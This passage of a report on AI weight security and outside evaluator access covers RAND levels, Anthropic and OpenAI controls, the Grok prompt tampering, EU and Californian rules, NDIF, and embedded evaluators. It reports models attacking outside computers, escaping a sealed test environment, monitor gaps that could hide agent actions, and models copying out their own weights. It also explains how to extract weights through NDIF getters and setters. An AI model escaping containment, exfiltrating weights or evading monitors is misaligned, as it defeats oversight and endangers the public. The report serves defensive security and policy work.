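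Anthropic also introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth, which it called preliminary and experimental. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It has not published the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic said that setting the limits had an immediate benefit because its staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

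ASL-3 is meant to stop a narrower range of insiders than RAND's SL3. Anthropic aimed to stop "basic" insiders, whom it defined as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who include anyone who has standing access or can request temporary access. Two-person approval applies to these people and should make theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim it would stop them. Anthropic also listed "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the problems it still had to reduce.

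OpenAI described similar controls in a 2024 post about its research systems. Its internal software can require several people to approve access to sensitive resources, including weights, and can make that access temporary.

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced further measures after their models attacked outside computers in 2026. To test its models, Anthropic had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and a contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI then set out plans to improve security around such models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

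Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists these changes to its own systems:

- Fewer human and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.
- Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which vLLM's administrative requests do not require.
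- Staff can see more of what is happening on each machine as it happens.

Most of this work came before the incidents. Anthropic's security team began it in early April, when the team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and they could return to their old jobs only after meeting set targets.

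Anthropic is also testing the isolated networks that RAND recommends for the highest security levels. In May 2026 it doubted they would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows ordinary work, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. The prototypes mostly left out the physical security that such networks would need.

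### What outsiders have been able to check

No company publicly states which RAND security level (SL) it has reached, according to the speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. The speaker also said researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fail SL2.

Companies use RAND's levels to describe goals. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models with certain dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 names SL4 in its industry-wide recommendations and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. In its roadmap, however, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections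 for its own current models.

Almost everything known about these controls comes from the companies. Anthropic reports that outside auditors reviewed its early ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements, but it has not said what those improvements were. It also holds several standard security certifications, which are some evidence of a well-run security programme but do not show how fast data can leave a cluster or how often staff bypass an approval. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is a fair reason, but outsiders cannot check the details it removes.

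The incidents led to more outside scrutiny. By early September, OpenAI had published an independent review of its incident, written by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic was still planning one. These reviews concern what the models did in tests, not the security of their weights.

The Anthropic incidents bear on how quickly a company notices trouble, and a bandwidth limit is useful only if the company notices in time. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office found no indication that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The test environment belonged to another company, and Anthropic acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records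 after the fact. Anthropic may watch the machines that hold its weights much more closely, but at 1 megabit a second, three months is about long enough to copy the whole trillion-parameter model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. For 11 months, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Someone who can use a model with its protections off does not need to steal its weights, so RAND's SL3 forbids separate routes that avoid monitoring of the most capable models.

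### Unauthorized changes

Someone with access can also alter a model without stealing it. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

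xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and it would have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review. This was also the second such case in three months. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI said that the employee had not asked for approval.

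RAND's report covers only theft, but its advice on approvals applies here. It calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code and stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this approval, for example by using a "force submit" option in the review software or editing the files directly. RAND also recommends keeping a protected reference copy of important software and frequently comparing it with what is running. If xAI had done this for its prompts, it could have found the change before users did.

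Publishing the prompt lets the public object to its contents, but doesn't prove that the live system uses the published version. Attested machines like Apple's could prove this if their measurements included the prompt. Anthropic's check on the weights would probably miss an altered prompt unless the checking system also had its own record of the correct prompt.

### What European and Californian rules require

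The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific about staff access than California's law. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security commitments cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

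Under the Code, signatories should approve each person and program that can reach unreleased weights, require multi-factor authentication and check these permissions at least every six months. Any software interface to the weights must undergo a security review for leaks, and companies should harden these interfaces with methods such as output limits. Anyone who has or might reasonably obtain access to the weights must undergo a background check. These measures resemble RAND's SL3, but the Code sets no limit on the number of people with access or on the data rate. Signatories can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

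California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding but leaves the choice of controls to the company. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

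A company could comply by describing weak controls and then following them, although publishing the description would expose it to criticism. The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorized access to weights, or their theft or alteration, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft that had not yet hurt anyone might therefore not have to report it as a critical safety incident. The weight-security duty would not cover a case like Grok's either, because a system prompt is not part of the weights.

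### When the operator is an AI agent

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now do some of the work that these rules assign to people. Anthropic reports that by April 2026 its internal use of agents had outgrown its traditional methods of controlling and monitoring access.

Many of RAND's rules for staff depend on the staff being human. A company cannot run a criminal background check on an AI agent or deter it with the threat of prosecution. Limiting access to 20 people does little if each of them can start a hundred agents with the same access. Requiring an employee to touch a physical key still works, but only if she touches it for each sensitive action and does not leave an agent running in a session she has already unlocked.

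Limits on data and hardware apply equally to people and agents. A slow connection delays copying the weights whoever starts it, provided the limit covers all of an employee's agents together. RAND's SL4 also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights. RAND intended this to stop an intruder who takes over several employees' computers and approves a change overnight. The wait would be just as useful against an agent that works faster than its supervisors can review its changes.

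Two-person approval gives less protection if the requester and the approver both rely on the same model, because one hidden fault, or one malicious instruction that the model follows, could affect both. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. This may leave reviewers more time for important changes, but the company would need someone to check independently which files count as sensitive.

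Regulators and companies have begun to treat models as possible insider threats. The EU's Code requires signatories to guard against insider threats, including models that try to copy their own weights out or sabotage a system. Anthropic has built a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now also uses a version of it in some training.

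The most specific published rule on agents' credentials comes from Anthropic. It asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep their API keys outside the environment where the agent works, so that the agent can use the service but cannot read the key or take it elsewhere. By default, the environment should have no other outside connection, and the testers should verify this before each evaluation. Anthropic says it follows the same practices in its own cyber evaluations.

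Anthropic has published less about agents that do everyday work inside the company. In its August post, it reported fewer automated accounts with standing access to weights, but did not say how many remain, what they can do or how often their credentials expire. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Each agent needs its own account for those records to show whether a person or an agent acted, because if an agent opens the weights through an employee's login, the log will show that the employee opened them.

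## Giving outside researchers and inspectors access to model internals

An inspector who wants to check a company's claims about a model may need to see its weights, its activations or the company's internal records. But each person who can read these could leak them, and an intruder could steal that person's account. An inspector who studies activations from real conversations may also be able to recover what users typed.

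### What an inspector can miss by only asking questions

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. An inspector sends 1,000 requests for such help and gets 1,000 refusals. The model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the requests before they reached it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief would not run the filter.

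Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call it black-box access when an inspector can only send inputs and study outputs. They point out that nobody can try every input, so an inspector may miss a fault that only an unusual phrase triggers. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

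White-box access covers a model's weights and activations and lets inspectors compute gradients, which show how a small change to each of these numbers would change the output. Inspectors can use gradients to search systematically for an input that defeats the safeguards. They can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has a dangerous ability it does not normally display. Casper and colleagues want inspectors to see the developer's code, training data and internal test results as well, because some faults are easier to trace with these materials.

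*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit needs at least black-box access. This access lets auditors test what the system does, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper does not settle when an inspector needs more. In the example above, the 1,000 requests are good evidence of what customers get today, but the inspector needs to test the model without its filter to learn what a thief would get.

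Deeper access does not guarantee a reliable answer. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

### Lending the model without handing it over

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. A developer who gives out the file cannot take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. With structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model through a controlled interface. Some controls govern who may use the model and for what, and others stop users from getting around those rules by altering or copying the model.

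Shevlane suggests that academics could use structured access to run interpretability tests on a private model. In response to the criticism that structured access leaves developers with too much power, he says that another body could decide who gets access, or governments could regulate the decision. Casper and colleagues propose a permissive version, "de facto white-box" access, in which an inspector can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

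Developers object that even controlled access can reveal too much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of the company's computing resources, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure could be hard on small groups with few experts.

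The objection is strongest against giving access to the weights and weaker against letting an inspector take a single measurement on the company's own machine. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

### How NDIF runs an outsider's experiment

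The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the most fully documented attempt to give outsiders remote access to model internals. It is free for researchers and runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It offers only models whose weights are already public, which excludes Claude and GPT-4, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed it so that companies could adopt it for models whose weights they keep private.

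In their original design, an experiment ran as follows:

1. The researcher writes Python code with the NNsight library, describing which internal values to read or change. The library does not run the code yet. It turns the code into an intervention graph, a record of each operation and how the operations connect.
2. Getters in the graph carry values from the model into the experiment, and setters carry values from the experiment back into the model. In the earlier example that changed "truth" to "lie", a setter would write the number 10 into three neurons.
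3. The graph must not contain a loop. An experiment cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 16.
4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as structured text. NDIF passes it to machines that already have the model loaded, each of which holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph.
5. The machines carry out the model's steps and the researcher's steps in the right order.
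6. The researcher gets back only the values she marked with `.save()`.

Many researchers can share one loaded copy of the model, which saves a lot of hardware. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. In tests, NDIF ran a standard experiment faster than a separate research machine did for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

To isolate users from one another, NDIF applies each experiment's changes only to that experiment's run and leaves the model unaltered. Users work with a copy of the parameters and cannot directly access the originals.

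NDIF leaves authorization to the organizations that publish the models. Before NNsight can send a request, it must download a description of the model's structure from Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, where the publisher decides who may download it. This check is reasonable for public models, but it would be weak for a secret model if it happened only on the researcher's side, because someone who obtained the description another way might be able to send a request without permission. The server itself would need to check the researcher's identity.

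### Current versions run general code

Newer versions of NNsight offer less protection than the restricted graph did. According to the documentation for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, researchers write ordinary Python inside a marked block, and the same block can run on NDIF's machines. NDIF's documentation describes its server as running "user-submitted intervention code".

A server can check the operations in a graph against a list of permitted ones, whereas general Python code can also open files, start programs and connect to other machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had themselves criticised Garçon, Anthropic's internal research tool, for running arbitrary code. They considered this unsafe when several users share one model, so each user needs a separate copy.

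A private NDIF server with no authentication configured treats every request as trusted unless the request specifies otherwise, and runs trusted code in the same process as the model weights. The sender then has roughly the same access as someone with a debugger attached to that process. NDIF's developers intend this default for people who run a server only for themselves, and tell them to turn on authentication before anyone else can reach it.

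A separate setting runs each untrusted request in its own new process. One standard installation method turns this on, but the published container image and installation from source do not. NDIF's developers warn that this is "process separation, not a security boundary". In normal use, a separate process keeps an experiment's code away from the model's memory, but the code may still be able to reach files, the network or other processes on the machine.

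A company that keeps its model's weights secret would need stronger isolation. It could run each experiment in its own virtual machine, with no network connection, no stored credentials and a limit on computing time. A channel to the model would carry only the values the experiment reads or writes.

Even perfect isolation would not stop a researcher from copying weights through getters and setters. Part of each layer multiplies a list of neuron values, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to give y = Wx. If a setter changes one neuron to 1 and all the others to 0, y equals one column of W, and a getter can save it. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each such list, so a researcher could copy the whole matrix with 14,336 readings. That model's weights are already public, but the method would work equally well on a model whose weights are secret.

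The company therefore also has to limit how much researchers can save. Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 16 GB. With a limit of 10 MB a day, a researcher could save about 1,200 hidden states a day, which is enough for many experiments. Copying the model would take more than four years. As with RAND's quotas, the company would also need a combined limit for all researchers.

Petals, another shared system, avoids running outsiders' code on its servers by sending hidden states to the researcher's own machine, which changes them and sends them back. Experiments that change hidden states are much slower this way than on NDIF, and Petals sends out more activations than an NDIF experiment needs to.

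### Four ways to arrange an inspection

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | What can leak | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The internal values that the interface returns | Saved values, or the whole model if isolation and output limits fail | Anyone with the same access, if the company offers everyone the same model |
| Supervised work on site | Code, documents, records and staff, as agreed | Whatever the visitor remembers or manages to copy | The visitor and the company; the public has to trust the report |
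| Secure enclave | The output of a test that both sides agreed on | That output, plus anything a physical attack extracts | Both sides, by remote attestation |
| Full copy of the weights | The whole model, but not how the company trained it | The whole model, permanently | Anyone with a copy |

NDIF has tried the first arrangement on a large scale, including a pilot with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Other researchers can repeat an NDIF experiment by running the same code. If the model were secret, they would also need evidence that the company had connected them to the model its customers use.

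An evaluator with remote access also has to control its own staff's access. On the platform that METR built for its evaluations, a login token lists the groups of models that a person may use, and a gateway checks the token before passing on a request. Each job receives temporary credentials limited to that job, so an intruder who stole them should not be able to read another job's data.

METR and Redwood Research tried working under supervision at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

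The two researchers found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. This is good evidence that outside researchers with inside access can find faults a company has missed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

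A secure enclave could keep the weights secret from the inspector and the test questions secret from the developer. Both sides first agree on a test program and on what it may output. Each then uses remote attestation to check that the machine is running that program with debugging off. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the inspector sends the encrypted questions. The machine runs the test and releases only the agreed result and a hash of the weights. The inspector can compare this hash with an attested hash from the servers that customers use.

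The agreement has to specify the output in advance so that the inspector cannot use a scoring rule to extract weights. This makes an enclave better for repeating a known test than for exploring a model, where the inspector bases each question on the last finding. The enclave's protections would also fail against someone who had extracted the hardware's attestation key. METR's staff have instead worked on company equipment at OpenAI and Anthropic.

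Researchers can already download full copies of public models, but many lack the hardware and engineering needed to study the large ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on model internals. About 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 per cent on a standard knowledge test, although much better models were free to download.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

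On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, observe training and speak to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but does not specify how.

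Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Six METR employees have a workspace and company equipment, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that Anthropic's staff can share almost everything with them except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. Without the architecture details, METR could find it hard to interpret activations, so its access may cover much of the company but still fall short of what Casper and colleagues mean by white-box.

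METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance. Anthropic told Reuters that other evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Evaluators had asked in an open letter that nobody in this role have other significant business with the company under review, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

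OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will test whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
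- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

They can receive source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, "based on what each evaluation needs". Access to a checkpoint could mean permission to run the model or to read its weights. Letting them read the weights is far riskier for OpenAI.

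Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not fulfill Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he is right. An evaluator with access for one project may need a new agreement to follow an unexpected finding into another part of the company, while an employee can do so without one.

The main dispute has been over control of publication. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after publicly supporting the evaluators' independence. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over full reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. In the summer pilot, however, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the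 redactions.

Heavy redaction can prevent readers from checking a study's conclusions. In November METR published a separate study, based on Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could also help others speed up their AI development.

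Evaluators may also soften a report to keep their access. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they received a more complete set of records only on their third visit. They stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had affected how they wrote and redacted the report.

OpenAI's staff may be reluctant to talk to evaluators as well. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

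### The European Commission's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model without the company's agreement. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model to check whether the company complies with the Act, if the company's documents are not enough to show this, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

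The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request, and set a deadline. It can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover weights and activations, but it does not name them, and a company could argue that narrower access would be enough. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

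It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power yet. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, which may settle a question without a formal demand. If the Commission obtained a full copy of a leading model's weights, it and its experts would have to protect that copy as carefully as the company protects its own.
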